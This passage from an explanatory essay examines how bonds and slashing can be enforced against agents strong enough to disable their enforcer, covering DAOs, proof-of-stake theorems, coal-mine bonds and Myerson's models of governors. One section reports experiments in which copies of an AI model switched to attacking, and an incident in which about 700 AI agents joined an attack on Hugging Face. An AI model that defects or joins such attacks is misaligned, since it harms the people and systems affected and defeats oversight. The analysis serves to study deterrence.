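These defenses make it harder to pass a proposal, which protects a treasury but can also protect an offender. If voters must pass a proposal to take a bond, an offender needs only one corrupt veto holder to keep its bond, and a delay gives it time to withdraw the money. A DAO that wants to protect its treasury and still be able to punish would need different rules for spending and for taking bonds. For example, it could freeze a disputed bond at once and let the veto apply only to its release.

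The members of Indexed Finance had no veto and defended themselves by threatening to lock away the failing project's remaining assets forever. In November 2023, they narrowly voted down an attempt to take those assets. They then proposed to transfer control to a program that nobody could operate. A second attacker bought enough tokens to win any new vote, but voting on the members' proposal had already begun, so those tokens did not count in it. The members' proposal was also due to take effect before any proposal from the attacker could. Neither side wanted the assets locked away. The attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000, and the members handed control to a group of former contributors.

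## When slashing can and cannot reach an attacker who controls a blockchain

The attackers who took over DAOs usually left the underlying blockchain intact, but an attacker can also attack the blockchain itself. On a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators lock up coins as a bond and vote on each new block of transactions, with more weight given to validators who lock up more coins. If a validator cheats, the others should slash its bond by recording the loss on the ledger.

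In proof of stake, the bond exists only as an entry in the ledger, and an attacker with enough votes can influence what the ledger records. This makes proof of stake an unusually pure test of whether a bond can still be enforced after a defection that disables its enforcer.

The typical attack is a double spend. An attacker sends coins to an exchange, withdraws dollars for them, and then produces a second version of the ledger in which the payment never happened. It is a consistency violation if honest participants have accepted conflicting versions as final.

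An attack on a blockchain can leave clear evidence. Suppose a blockchain has 100 equal validators and a block needs 67 votes. Two conflicting blocks need 134 votes between them, so at least 34 validators must have voted for both, and their signatures prove it. Making sure that somebody can still take their coins is harder.

### What counts as an expensive attack

Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which influence depends on computing power. The machines are outside the ledger, so no program can confiscate them. Bitcoin's designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, suggested that a powerful attacker would still follow the rules, because fraud would reduce the value of the attacker's own coins. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, reply that the evidence for such a fall in price is weak, and that a fall would hurt honest holders as much as the attacker.

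They call a protocol (the rules that participants' software follows) "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC, if it meets two conditions while the price of the coin stays fixed:

- Honest participants can always recover everything they invested.
- After any consistency violation, the attackers as a group cannot recover everything they invested.

Suppose honest validators hold 60 coins and attackers hold 40. An attack that only halves the coin's price does not count as expensive in the required sense, because everyone loses half the value of their coins. It does count if slashing destroys 34 of the attackers' coins and leaves the honest validators' 60 intact.

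Losses after an attack matter because the resources needed for one can be cheap to hold. An attacker needs the coins or machines only while the attack lasts, so the cost is closer to rent than to the purchase price. If validators together earn $100,000 an hour and an attack takes an hour, holding enough resources costs less than $200,000 under Budish and colleagues' formula, even if those resources are worth billions.

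### Three results

Whether a protocol can be EAAC depends on whether honest participants are assumed to stay active and whether their messages are assumed to arrive within a known time.

| Honest participants | Message delays | Attacker's share of resources | Can a protocol be EAAC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May be inactive | Limited | One half | No |
| Stakeholders always active | Unlimited for a time | One third | No |
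| Stakeholders always active | Limited | Less than two thirds | Yes |

The two negative results show that an attacker large enough to cause a consistency violation is also large enough to escape targeted punishment, and a larger bond does not help. Under the same assumptions, known protocols prevent consistency violations by any smaller attacker, so those attackers cause no violation to punish.

The first proof uses two groups, X and Y, with equal resources. The members of X, who are all attackers, stop communicating with Y and privately build their own version of the ledger, as if Y had gone offline. Y carries on without X, because the protocol has to keep working when honest participants are inactive. The two groups finalize conflicting transactions, and then X publishes everything it held back.

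Someone who arrives later sees two histories, either of which could have come from honest people after the other group stopped sending messages. If the protocol punishes group X when X hid its messages, it must also punish X when X was honest and group Y hid its messages, because the messages on record are identical. No rule can therefore punish the guilty group and spare the honest one in both cases.

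The proof works only because each group can finalize transactions alone. A protocol that waited for more than half of the resources to take part would have stopped X, but it would also halt whenever too many honest participants were offline. Ethereum deals with this through an "inactivity leak", which gradually takes stake from validators that stop voting. Budish and colleagues see the leak as an economic way to enforce the assumption that stakeholders are active.

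The second proof divides validators into three equal groups. X and Z are honest, and Y consists of attackers. A network failure delays all messages between X and Z, but both can still reach Y. Y pretends to each honest group that it has heard nothing from the other. A protocol that tolerates the silence of just under a third of its validators has to carry on, so X and Y finalize one ledger while Y and Z finalize another.

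On both ledgers, Y then withdraws its stake and sells it. When the delayed messages arrive, X and Z discover the conflict, but Y has nothing left to slash. Collection fails at the third step, as it does for the landlord who has already returned the deposit. If the price of the coin falls, whoever bought Y's stake bears the loss.

Attackers can also escape slashing when message delays have a limit, if they can cash out before the slowest message arrives. A one-day wait for withdrawals doesn't protect against an attacker who can stop two groups from communicating for a week. The wait must therefore be based on how long messages might take during an attack, even if they normally arrive within a second. Budish and colleagues cite this as a justification for Ethereum's long withdrawal delays.

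### How to slash an attacker with less than two thirds

For the positive result, Budish and colleagues name three requirements for punishment:

1. Every consistency violation must produce proof of guilt against at least some of the attackers.
2. All honest participants must receive the proof before the attackers can cash out.
3. Honest participants must then agree on a new state of the ledger, with the slashing carried out.

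In the blockchain protocol Tendermint, validators vote on each block in two rounds. Their votes provide the proof of guilt, but that proof can come too late. Attackers can withhold some of their second-round votes for one block, help finalize a conflicting block, and release the withheld votes after their stake is gone.

A third round of voting closes this gap. An honest validator casts a third-round vote only after seeing a complete set of second-round votes, so it already holds part of the evidence when the violation occurs. Attackers with less than two thirds of the stake cannot complete any round without an honest validator's vote. The evidence therefore always reaches an honest validator, and withdrawn stake stays locked long enough for the evidence to reach everyone else.

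The protocol uses two time limits. In normal operation, it runs at network speed, with delays of perhaps a second. During an attack, it allows a much longer delay, Δ*, of perhaps a day or a week, so that people can contact each other by other means if the network fails.

The recovery procedure runs at the slower speed. One validator acts as leader and proposes a new starting block. This block keeps every transaction confirmed before the period in which the violation occurred. It also slashes at least a third of the voting stake by making it unspendable, and includes proof of guilt for every coin it slashes. The validators then sign the proposal and pass it on in rounds that each last Δ*. This method comes from an older protocol by Dolev and Strong.

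In each round, a validator accepts a new proposal only if it has signatures from as many different validators as the round number, including the leader, so round 5 requires five signatures. If up to 66 of 100 validators may be dishonest, the procedure runs for 67 rounds. A proposal that first reaches a validator in the last round must carry 67 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent it to everyone else. A dishonest leader therefore cannot show different proposals to different honest validators without all of them finding out.

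If the honest validators end up with exactly one valid proposal, they sign it, and the blockchain can restart from there. Otherwise another leader tries. With a Δ* of one day, a single attempt in this example would take 67 days. Budish and colleagues say they chose simplicity over speed.

An ordinary vote would be quicker but might fail. Suppose attackers hold 50 of 90 coins and lose 30 of them. They still have 20 of the remaining 60, and that third is enough to block a Tendermint vote.

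Slashing may not take all of the attackers' stake, because they can cause a violation by misusing only a third of all the stake and keep the rest of their coins out of it. An attacker with 40% of the stake can keep at most a sixth of its coins, one with 60% can keep 44%, and one just below two thirds can keep about half. In the largest attacks, a bond of 100 therefore deters only as much as a bond of about 50 that the attacker is sure to lose.

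A blockchain can raise the two-thirds limit by requiring more votes for each block. If it requires 80%, it can punish attackers with up to 80% of the stake. But validators with just over 20% can then stop the chain by refusing to vote.

### Recovering from repeated attacks

An attacker that keeps some of its stake might attack again. In *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) work out how often this can happen. They add a recovery procedure to any protocol that produces proof of guilt, and each recovery removes at least a third of the remaining validators.

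In the standard case, an attacker with less than five ninths of the validators can cause one violation but not two. If it starts with 49 of 90, it loses 30 and has 19 of the remaining 60, which is less than the third it needs for a second violation. An attacker with 59 of 90 can cause two violations, because it has 29 of 60 after the first recovery, and it has 9 of 40 after the second. If the attacker has more than two thirds, no protocol can limit both the number of violations and how far back each one reaches.

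Each recovery cancels only transactions finalized within the previous 2Δ*. If Δ* is a week, a recovery could still cancel two weeks of payments. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also prove that if message delays are unbounded, no protocol can guarantee a limit on how much history a recovery will cancel.

Their procedure needs no outside administrator to decide whom to remove. They consider this important because participants may not agree on who should have that authority. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) uses a similar procedure in a general method for turning protocols with a fixed set of validators into proof-of-stake ones.

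*BlueBottle* (2025) instead gives the task to a second group of validators, called guards. If 30 of the 51 core validators were attackers, the guards would identify and remove at least 11 of them. The 21 honest validators would then be a majority of the 40 or fewer who remained, and could run the recovery. This works only if most of the guards are honest, so an attacker could defeat it by capturing the guards too.

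### Why latecomers need outside help

All these procedures rely on honest participants being online when the evidence arrives, so somebody who has been offline for a year is less protected. Validators who left long ago may sell their old signing keys cheaply, because they have no stake left to lose. A buyer can start from a block made when those keys controlled the vote, build a different history from there, and gradually replace the old validators with new ones it controls.

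The returning user finds two complete histories. The signatures prove that the old validators signed both, but those validators have withdrawn their bonds. The attacker controls one of the two current validator sets, and the user cannot tell which.

Tas, Tse and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* that, without a trusted source outside the blockchain, no proof-of-stake protocol can both keep processing transactions and guarantee that every violation leaves at least one validator slashable in every user's view. They call a validator slashable in a user's view if the user has proof of its guilt and the validator has not yet withdrawn its stake.

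This is compatible with the positive result of Budish and colleagues, who assume that honest participants stay honest permanently. Tas and colleagues assume that every validator becomes dishonest once it leaves, and require the guarantee to hold for users who missed the attack.

Two technical remedies fall short when attackers control most of the votes. On some blockchains, validators are supposed to delete old keys, but attackers can keep them. Other blockchains add computations that take a known minimum time, so that nobody can fake an old history quickly, but attackers can run those computations for a secret history while building the public one.

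Users often rely on other people to tell them which history is genuine. Reaching agreement this way is slow, so blockchains make validators wait before withdrawing their stake. Tas and colleagues put the wait in 2022 at about 13 days on Ethereum, 14 on Avalanche and 21 on blockchains in the Cosmos network.

They propose using Bitcoin as the outside source instead. Validators regularly post a signed fingerprint of their latest block to Bitcoin, and users follow the history with the earlier fingerprint. In tests, this cut the withdrawal delay to less than five hours, for less than $10,000 a year in Bitcoin fees. However, attackers who control more than two thirds of the votes can post fingerprints of blocks they keep hidden. Users then have to stop accepting new blocks, so the attackers cannot rewrite the ledger but can halt it.

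### Moving the stake to another ledger

A slashable validator may still keep its coins, because attackers with more than a third of the votes can keep the evidence off the ledger. Honest users then have to organize the slashing themselves. *Bitcoin Staking* (Dong, Tse and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by holding the bond on a different blockchain from the one it protects.

If a blockchain's stake is held on its own ledger, an attacker can borrow more than two thirds of the stake, cause a violation, withdraw the coins and repay the loan. The attacker loses nothing because it controls the ledger on which the stake should have been slashed. If the stake is instead bitcoin held on the Bitcoin blockchain, controlling the other blockchain does not release it.

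Bitcoin cannot examine evidence from another blockchain, so the design makes a cheating validator reveal the private key to its own bond. Each signature has the form

s = k + xe,

where x is the validator's private key, k is a secret number that the validator must use for a particular position in the chain, and e depends on the block it signs. One signature reveals neither x nor k. If the validator signs two different blocks for the same position, k cancels out:

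x = (s₁ − s₂) / (e₁ − e₂).

With x = 5 and k = 7, for example, blocks with e = 2 and e = 4 give signatures of 17 and 27. Dividing the difference between the signatures, 10, by the difference between the e values, 2, gives the key, 5. Real signatures use the same calculation with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. Anyone who extracts the key can use it to destroy the bond, so nobody has to judge the case.

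Some violations in Tendermint do not involve signing two blocks for the same position, so Dong and colleagues add a last round of signing. More than two thirds of the stake must complete this round before a block counts as final. Any two conflicting final blocks then expose the keys of more than a third of the stake, even if attackers control all the stake.

The bond must still be in place when the key leaks. An attacker might withdraw its bitcoins while the protected blockchain still counts its votes, so the two blockchains regularly record each other's state. The design also needs a committee to make sure that slashed coins go to an address nobody can spend from, because Bitcoin's rules cannot enforce this. To save its bond, an attacker who defeats the protected blockchain then has to corrupt every committee member or defeat Bitcoin.

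A version of this design has secured the Babylon blockchain since April 2025. A year later, it held more than 58,000 bitcoins, worth about $4 billion, and paid their owners 0.05% a year. At those prices, the whole bond costs Babylon about $2 million a year.

### When the profit exceeds the loss

An attack can be expensive in the EAAC sense and still be profitable. The definition requires attackers to lose some of their investment, but it doesn't count what they gain elsewhere. If they lose $11 billion in stake and steal $12 billion from exchanges, they make a net profit of $1 billion.

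Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, compare the assets on Ethereum with the stake an attacker would risk. In June 2023, Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets but only $33 billion in stake. An attack would put at least a third of that stake, or $11 billion, at risk, which looks far too little to protect $410 billion.

Validators cannot take other people's assets, because honest users' software would reject the invalid transfer. Deb and colleagues therefore count a payment as at risk only if somebody hands over something outside the ledger in return, such as dollars from an exchange. Even then, the payment is at risk only while the public would be unable to tell which of two conflicting histories came first.

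| When attackers reveal the second history | Can the public identify the original? | Can the original ledger slash them? |
|---|---|---|
| At almost the same time as the first | No | Yes |
| Later, but while their stake is still locked | Yes, after discussion | Yes |
| After their stake has left | Yes, if they were online | No |

If exchanges pay out $1 billion an hour and the confusion could last three hours, attackers can gain about $3 billion, less than the $11 billion they would lose. An exchange can protect itself completely by waiting three hours before it pays.

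Deb and colleagues also explain why a falling price is a poor substitute for slashing. Suppose each of 300 validators has a stake of 100 and earns a reward of 5 for honesty. A briber offers each of them 6 if the attack fails and 1 if it succeeds. If the attack fails, an honest validator has 105 and a bribed one has 106. If it succeeds and the coin becomes worthless, an honest validator has nothing and a bribed one has 1. Validators are therefore better off taking the bribe either way, and a successful attack using 100 of them could cost the briber as little as 100 in total. If slashing would take each bribed validator's stake, the briber would have to offer those 100 validators about 100 each, or 10,000 in total.

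Existing blockchains usually destroy slashed coins, which does not compensate the victims. *STAKESURE* would instead use the coins as insurance for users who lose money in an attack.

*CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2025) limits attackers' profit by capping the value of transactions that validators can finalize within a given time. The paper proves that some such cap is necessary if validators will cheat for profit. With the cap, the stake of validators who provably cheated covers everything that attackers can spend twice. If the attacking validators hold less than two thirds of the stake, the protocol can fully repay honest users without creating new coins.

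A cap could slow a busy blockchain, so *CoBRA* confirms a transaction immediately if more than five sixths of the validators support it. On Ethereum and Cosmos, participation exceeded that level in more than 99% of the blocks examined. But Avarikioti and colleagues assume that validators ignore any profit the ledger does not guarantee, so their proof does not cover a cash bribe from someone the validators trust.

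### Attacks and punishments outside the theorems

The three EAAC results concern conflicting ledgers. Attackers can also refuse to vote or leave out particular transactions, and these attacks are harder to punish because an honest validator with a broken connection may look the same. Tas, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Babylon* that without outside trust, no proof-of-stake protocol can reliably identify who is responsible. Slashing rules also don't cover a takeover like the one on Steem, because the winners of an election can change the software without signing two conflicting blocks, which leaves no proof of guilt.

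The theorems also leave out some punishments. A collapse in the coin's price may deter an attacker who owns a large stake and cannot sell it in time, although the attacker could profit by betting on the collapse beforehand. Honest users can also abandon the captured ledger and start a copy without the attacker's coins, as Steem's dissenters did.

Courts can order an attacker to pay from other assets, or send the attacker to prison, long after the stake is gone, because they do not depend on the ledger. To do so, they have to connect a signing key to a person they can reach, but a proof of guilt on a blockchain identifies only the key.

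## Enforcers overwhelmed by too many defaults at once

A court that can act against any one attacker may be unable to act against a hundred in the same month, because it has a fixed number of judges and bailiffs and each case takes some of their time. If enough others offend at the same time, an offender can therefore keep its bond without bribing or defeating anyone.

### The tipping point

Suppose 100 agents have each posted a bond of 10, and each can gain 2 by defecting. The enforcer learns of every defection, but it can collect only 10 bonds before the remaining defectors move their money out of reach. If more than 10 agents defect, it collects from 10 of them at random.

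| Number of defectors | Chance that each loses its bond | Expected loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 2 |

A lone defector loses 10 to gain 2. If everybody defects, each agent expects to lose only 1 and still gains 2. The two sides balance at 50 defectors. In general, if the enforcer can collect K bonds of size B and each defector gains G, the tipping point is

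n* = K × B / G.

When fewer than 50 agents defect, each defector would have done better to comply, but when more than 50 defect, each agent still complying would do better to defect. Full compliance and full defection are therefore both stable with the same agents, bonds and enforcer, so years without a defection do not show that the enforcer could cope with 51.

In practice, each offender makes punishment less likely for the others. Ferrer (2010), in *Breaking the law when others do*, points out that economic models of law enforcement usually leave this effect out and assume that the chance of punishment depends only on how much the enforcer spends.

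Raising the bond above 20 moves the tipping point above 100, so defecting would not be profitable even if every agent did it. This works only if each agent has that much to post.

More capacity also helps, and it may lead to less punishment. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) shows that making punishment more likely can "tip" a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance. In the example, an enforcer facing 100 defectors collects 10 bonds a month and deters nobody. If it could collect 21, each defector would expect to lose 2.1, so all of them would do better to comply and the enforcer would have nothing to collect. It could then go back to a capacity of 10, because a lone defector would be certain to lose its bond.

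Enforcers have difficulty finding the extra capacity in time. Bond and Hagerty (2009) note in *Preventing crime waves* that tax offices and police forces depend mainly on trained staff, whose numbers they cannot increase quickly.

### Announcing whom the enforcer will punish first

An enforcer that cannot add capacity can still choose how to use what it has. Kleiman gives a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). Al and Bob face a rule that costs $10 to obey and carries a $15 penalty, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule and the enforcer picks one at random, each expects to pay $7.50. That is cheaper than obeying, so both break it.

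Now suppose the enforcer announces that it will punish Al first. Al obeys, because his penalty would be certain. Bob would then be the only offender if he disobeyed, so he obeys too, and the enforcer punishes nobody.

The same method works with 100 agents. The enforcer numbers them and promises to take the bonds of the lowest-numbered defectors first. Agents 1 to 10 comply because they would certainly lose their bonds if they defected, whatever the others did. The enforcer can then use its whole capacity on agents 11 to 20, who comply for the same reason, and so on up to agent 100, so full defection is no longer stable.

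Kleiman cites the HOPE probation program and a drug crackdown in High Point as signs that enforcers can put the idea into practice. His research report for the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, also stresses warning potential offenders directly.

The chain breaks if the agents at the front of the list cannot be deterred. Suppose agents 1 to 10 are insolvent and will default regardless. The enforcer uses all its capacity on them, and the other 90 can defect at no risk. Choosing at random could have kept those 90 honest, since an eleventh defector would have had a 10 in 11 chance of losing its bond. The list should therefore begin with agents that can still pay but would prefer to default.

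Agents near the end of the list must also believe that everyone ahead of them will comply. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, address both problems. They rank taxpayers by how much the authority can expect to collect per unit of enforcement capacity, and issue threats in small batches. An earlier account of the work by Chassang and Kapon describes a trial with 13,432 households in Lima, in which this method raised tax revenue by 9.4% over five months compared with the city's usual policy. The gain is useful, but it looks more like an improvement within a partly compliant population than a shift from one stable outcome to the other.

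A priority list also fails against agents that share their gains. If all 100 defect together, the first ten lose a total of 100, but the group gains 200 and can compensate them. A group needs at least 51 members to come out ahead, so there is still a tipping point, which is now the minimum size of a profitable conspiracy.

### Smaller forfeitures for smaller breaches

Bond and Hagerty instead suggest ending a wave of defections by taking less than the full bond for a minor breach. In their model, an enforcer watches two agents but can investigate only one, and it chooses whichever appears to have behaved worse. Its information is imperfect, so it sometimes picks the wrong one.

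Suppose each bond is 10, a serious breach gains 5.2 and a minor one gains 2.6. If both agents commit serious breaches, each has an even chance of losing 10 and comes out 0.2 ahead on average. An agent that switches to a minor breach has only a 30% chance of being the one investigated. If the penalty for a minor breach is also 10, an agent that switches loses 0.4 on average, so neither switches. If the penalty is 7, an agent that switches gains 0.5 on average, so one of them switches.

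The other agent is now the more suspicious of the two. It has a 70% chance of losing 10 for a gain of 5.2, so it does best to comply. The minor offender then becomes the more suspicious one. It has a 70% chance of losing 7 for a gain of 2.6, so it stops too. The smaller forfeiture ends the wave even though neither agent settles on minor breaches.

However, a reduced forfeiture can tempt agents that would otherwise have complied fully. Bond and Hagerty find that some level of reduced forfeiture always helps if agents tend to fall into the worst stable outcome, but that reducing the forfeiture often does harm if they tend toward the best one. They also find cases in which more investigators lead to more serious breaches. Extra investigators can raise the risk for a minor offender by more than they raise the risk of moving up to a serious breach, which weakens the reason to stop at a minor one.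 When agents tend toward the best outcome, better information about whom to investigate does not have this side effect.

### Coal-mine reclamation bonds

A regulator in West Virginia avoided collecting bonds because it feared that doing so would overwhelm its own cleanup fund. A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to restore the land they mine and to guarantee the money for that work. EPOnline's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018) reported that regulators held about $10.2 billion in guarantees.

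Some of these guarantees were self-bonds, promises backed only by the company's own finances. A self-bonded company that goes bankrupt may abandon the cleanup and lose the means to pay for it at the same time. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, all self-bonded, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, asked Congress to consider ending self-bonding, but Congress had passed no such law by February 2026.

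A surety bond is safer because a separate insurer promises the money, but one insurer may back many bonds. West Virginia requires a bond for each mining permit and keeps a Special Reclamation Fund for costs that the bonds do not cover. In March 2020, the state's environmental regulator sued ERP Environmental Fund, a coal company that had run out of cash and laid off all its employees. Patterson's *W.Va. Regulators Sue Coal Operator ERP, Here’s Why It Matters* reports that ERP held more than 100 permits, almost all acquired from another bankrupt company in 2015. The regulator had already issued 160 notices of violation and 118 orders to stop work.

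ERP's surety bonds totaled $115 million. Jackson Kelly's *New Suit Claims WVDEP Failed to Inform OSM of Potential SRF Funding* reports that environmental groups that later sued estimated the cleanup would cost $230 million. The state's fund had held just over $58 million the previous September, Patterson writes in a later article. On those figures, collecting every bond and emptying the fund would still have left a gap of about $57 million. The fund's income came from a tax of 12.9 cents per ton of coal, so the state would have had to tax about 440 million tons to fill the gap.

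The regulator told the court that taking over ERP's permits "would overwhelm the fund both financially and administratively". In a filing quoted in Morgan's *West Virginia Admits That Its Coal Mine Reclamation Bonding System*, it also warned of "potentially bankrupting" ERP's main surety. Although Morgan is a lawyer for the Sierra Club, which campaigns for stricter bonding, the quoted words are the regulator's.

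The regulator therefore asked the court to put a receiver in charge of ERP's mines instead of revoking the permits and taking the bonds. The insurer agreed to provide $1 million for the first 90 days. Pumping and treating water at just one of the mines cost $900,000 a year.

The regulator had noticed and judged the breaches and could still claim the bonds. It stopped at the fourth of the five steps of collection because carrying out the forfeiture might have left it unable to deal with any other abandoned mine. Larger bonds from the same insurer would not have solved this, since the insurer could pay no more than it had. The threat of forfeiture was also weakest against a company with many permits, where the state had most at stake.

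ERP's collapse is evidence of limited capacity, but not of agents defecting because they expect others to. Coal companies failed largely because demand for coal fell, and ERP was big enough to threaten the fund by itself. Other states had similar weaknesses. Morgan notes that Ohio's fund then held $22.2 million against $544.8 million in potential costs, and that restoring the mines of one bankrupt company, Murray Energy, would cost more than $200 million.

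West Virginia's problem outlasted the court case. In 2021, the Interior Department told the state that its coal mine cleanup program violated federal law, according to Greenwire's *U.S. Interior Dept. orders W.Va. to bolster coal mine cleanup program* (2021). The state's legislative auditor found no known plan for what to do if the money ran out, according to a West Virginia University briefing. The receiver was still at work in April 2025, when it appeared in court over a dispute with a county waste authority, as recorded in the Circuit Court of Kanawha County's *Order Regarding Motion of Special Receiver to Enforce Receivership Order* (2025).

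The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2026) reported that by September 2025 the reclamation fund had fallen to $16.0 million, of which $11.7 million was uncommitted. A separate fund for water treatment held another $207.9 million, and the state can transfer money from it to pay for reclamation as bills come due.

Many more mines may need cleaning up. GAO auditors found hundreds of long-idle mines still unrestored (Ward 2026, *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned*). Nationwide, 56% of 5,247 permitted coal operations had produced nothing since 2000 (Romero, *Coal mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages, watchdog says*). Not all of those operators are in default, but the federal agency that oversees them does not systematically track how long idle mines have gone unrestored.

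The same agency's staff fell 35%, from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. The same percentage cut in the example with 100 agents would lower the tipping point from 50 defectors to about 32. Staff numbers are only a rough measure of capacity here, because state regulators handle most of the bonds.

### Why copies of one AI model may default together

An enforcer can plan for a steady trickle of defaults if agents decide independently. Suppose each of the 100 agents has a 10% chance of defecting in a given month, so that 10 defect on average, exactly as many as the enforcer can handle. The chance that more than 50 defect in the same month depends on how closely their decisions are linked:

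| How the agents decide | Average number of defectors | Chance of more than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | Less than 1 in a trillion trillion |
| In ten independent groups of ten identical copies | 10 | About 1 in 6,800 |
| As 100 identical copies | 10 | 1 in 10 |

Copies of one AI model share the same learned parameters, so the same input tends to produce the same choice. A malicious instruction that works on one copy will probably work on many others, and an update from the developer can change them all on the same day. In Chupilkin's experiments, announcing the game's length made every copy of Anthropic's Sonnet switch from restraint to attack. News that an enforcer had lost half its staff might have a similar effect on a large group of copies.

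A human defector has to guess how many others will join in, but a copy can take its own conclusion as evidence of what the other copies will conclude. It may therefore compare only two outcomes: everybody complies and gains nothing, or everybody defects and comes out 1 ahead on average. In Bond and Hagerty's model, both agents also gain equally from a breach, and where there is more than one stable outcome, both prefer the one with more crime.

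Real copies are less uniform than this, because they receive different tasks and information and because language models usually generate text partly at random. METR's August 2026 report found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face.

To deter a group of N copies that act together, the bonds that the enforcer can collect must be worth more than the group's total gain:

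K × B > N × G.

If the enforcer can collect only 10 bonds and each copy gains 2 by defaulting, the bond must exceed 20 per copy for 100 copies and 200 per copy for 1,000. An operator can start another 900 copies far more quickly than a court can appoint judges. A program that slashes automatically can take 1,000 bonds almost as easily as one, but someone still has to judge disputed cases. If 1,000 copies commit the same breach in response to the same input, one judgment could settle all the cases, provided the rules allow the enforcer to combine them.

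## Governors and armies strong enough to overthrow the ruler who pays them

A single agent can also defeat the enforcer by force, often with weapons the enforcer supplied. A king who wants taxes from a distant province needs a governor with soldiers there, and the governor can lead those soldiers against him. The theory of this problem is the oldest worked-out account of agents who can defeat their principal. Around 360 BCE, the Greek writer Xenophon attributed the success of Cyrus, founder of the Persian Empire, to his reputation for paying his captains generously. Modern models also cover how much a ruler has to promise and why anyone should believe him.

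### What a governor must have to lose

Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, studies a prince whose governors can steal in secret or rebel openly. The prince cannot see the theft, but he can see costly crises in the province, which happen more often under a corrupt governor. Myerson (2009) gives the main formulas in a lecture on an earlier version of the model.

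The central quantity is the governor's credit, the present value of all the rewards the governor can still expect from the prince. This credit is a continuation value, V, that the prince owes the governor.

To deter theft, each crisis must reduce the governor's credit by

τ = (yearly gain from theft) / (extra crises per year that theft causes).

Suppose theft brings in 8 a year and raises the rate of crises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. The penalty τ per crisis is then 8/0.4, or 20, because an extra 0.4 crises a year at 20 each cancels the thief's gain.

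To deter rebellion, the governor's credit must never fall below D, the expected payoff from rebelling. If a governor has a 50% chance of seizing a throne worth 200, D is 100. A crisis can reduce the credit by τ at any time, so the credit beforehand must be at least D + τ, or 120 if τ is 20. If rebellion were impossible, a credit of 20 would be enough. The credit counts at full value because a rebel loses it even if he wins, whereas he would lose a posted bond only if he failed.

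A crisis should reduce a governor's credit from 120 to 100. The prince cannot leave the credit at 100, because the next crisis would reduce it to 80 and the governor would rebel. He also cannot announce a dismissal, because the governor learns of the crisis first and would rather rebel for an expected 100 than travel to court to receive nothing.

Myerson's solution is a trial with an uncertain result. The prince summons the governor to court, where the governor cannot rebel. The governor has a five in six chance of going home with a credit of 120 and a one in six chance of being dismissed with nothing. The trial is therefore worth 100 to the governor on average, just enough to make the journey worthwhile. For any credit U below D + 2τ, the chance of reinstatement is (U − τ)/(D + τ).

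Punishing a governor who is certain to lose his post but still has an army can give him a reason to disable the body punishing him, as it did with Julius Caesar. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* recounts that the Roman Senate removed him as governor of Gaul, which also ended his immunity from prosecution, and that he responded by marching on Rome. He then filled the Senate with his followers and had it name him dictator.

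### Why the prince ends up in debt to his governors

Candidates will pay for an office that comes with a credit of 120. If a candidate owns 30, the prince can charge 30 for the appointment, as in Becker and Stigler's scheme. Myerson assumes that no candidate owns as much as a rebellion would yield, so the fee never covers the full credit. In this example, each new appointment costs the prince a net 90.

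The ruler therefore wants as few dismissals as possible, and he can avoid them by keeping governors' credit well above the range in which a crisis leads to a trial. The cheapest plan is to promise them future pay instead of cash until their credit reaches H, the most they will trust him to owe. With interest at 5%, a new governor's credit grows by 8 in the first year if there is no crisis. If H is 300, the governor waits about fifteen years for any cash and then receives 17 a year. A crisis at that point cuts the credit to 280 and stops the cash for a little over a year, but does not lead to a trial.

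Myerson finds that such governors can become an entrenched aristocracy over time, with low turnover and large claims on the ruler. If corruption does little damage, the ruler may do best to forgive the losses of governors whose credit is low.

The debts also tempt the prince to dismiss his governors. If he dismisses one to whom he owes 300, he replaces that debt with one of 120 to a successor and collects a fee of 30, so he gains 210. Even when he tries a governor whose credit is at the minimum, he earns 30 by convicting and nothing by acquitting. He will therefore always prefer to convict unless somebody is watching how he reaches the verdict.

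If governors trust the prince to owe them only amounts less than D + τ, no system of rewards can deter both theft and rebellion. An agent can't post a bond larger than his wealth, and deferring his pay instead works only up to the amount the enforcer can credibly owe. Deterring a very strong agent requires a promise so large that the enforcer has a strong incentive to break it.

### A court that can bring the ruler down

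No court can make a sovereign pay his debts. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader whose debts are enforced by the people he owes, the captains who fight for him. After a victory, the leader can withhold their pay, but he will need them again when the next challenger arrives.

Suppose the leader's territory yields 100 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and fighting a battle costs a captain 5. A leader's chance of winning equals his share of the captains on the field. If he and every challenger have 15 captains each, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year, he must promise each captain 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile.

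| What the leader does after winning | Value to him |
|---|---|
| Pays all 15 captains | 417 |
| Secretly cheats seven and keeps eight | 443 |
| Cheats anyone and loses the support of all 15 | 400 |

If the captains never talk to each other, the leader does best to cheat seven of them. The other eight go on fighting because they don't know their side has shrunk. Captains who foresee this will not believe his promise to keep all 15. Myerson proves that such a leader would always be better off if he could commit to more captains than he can credibly keep.

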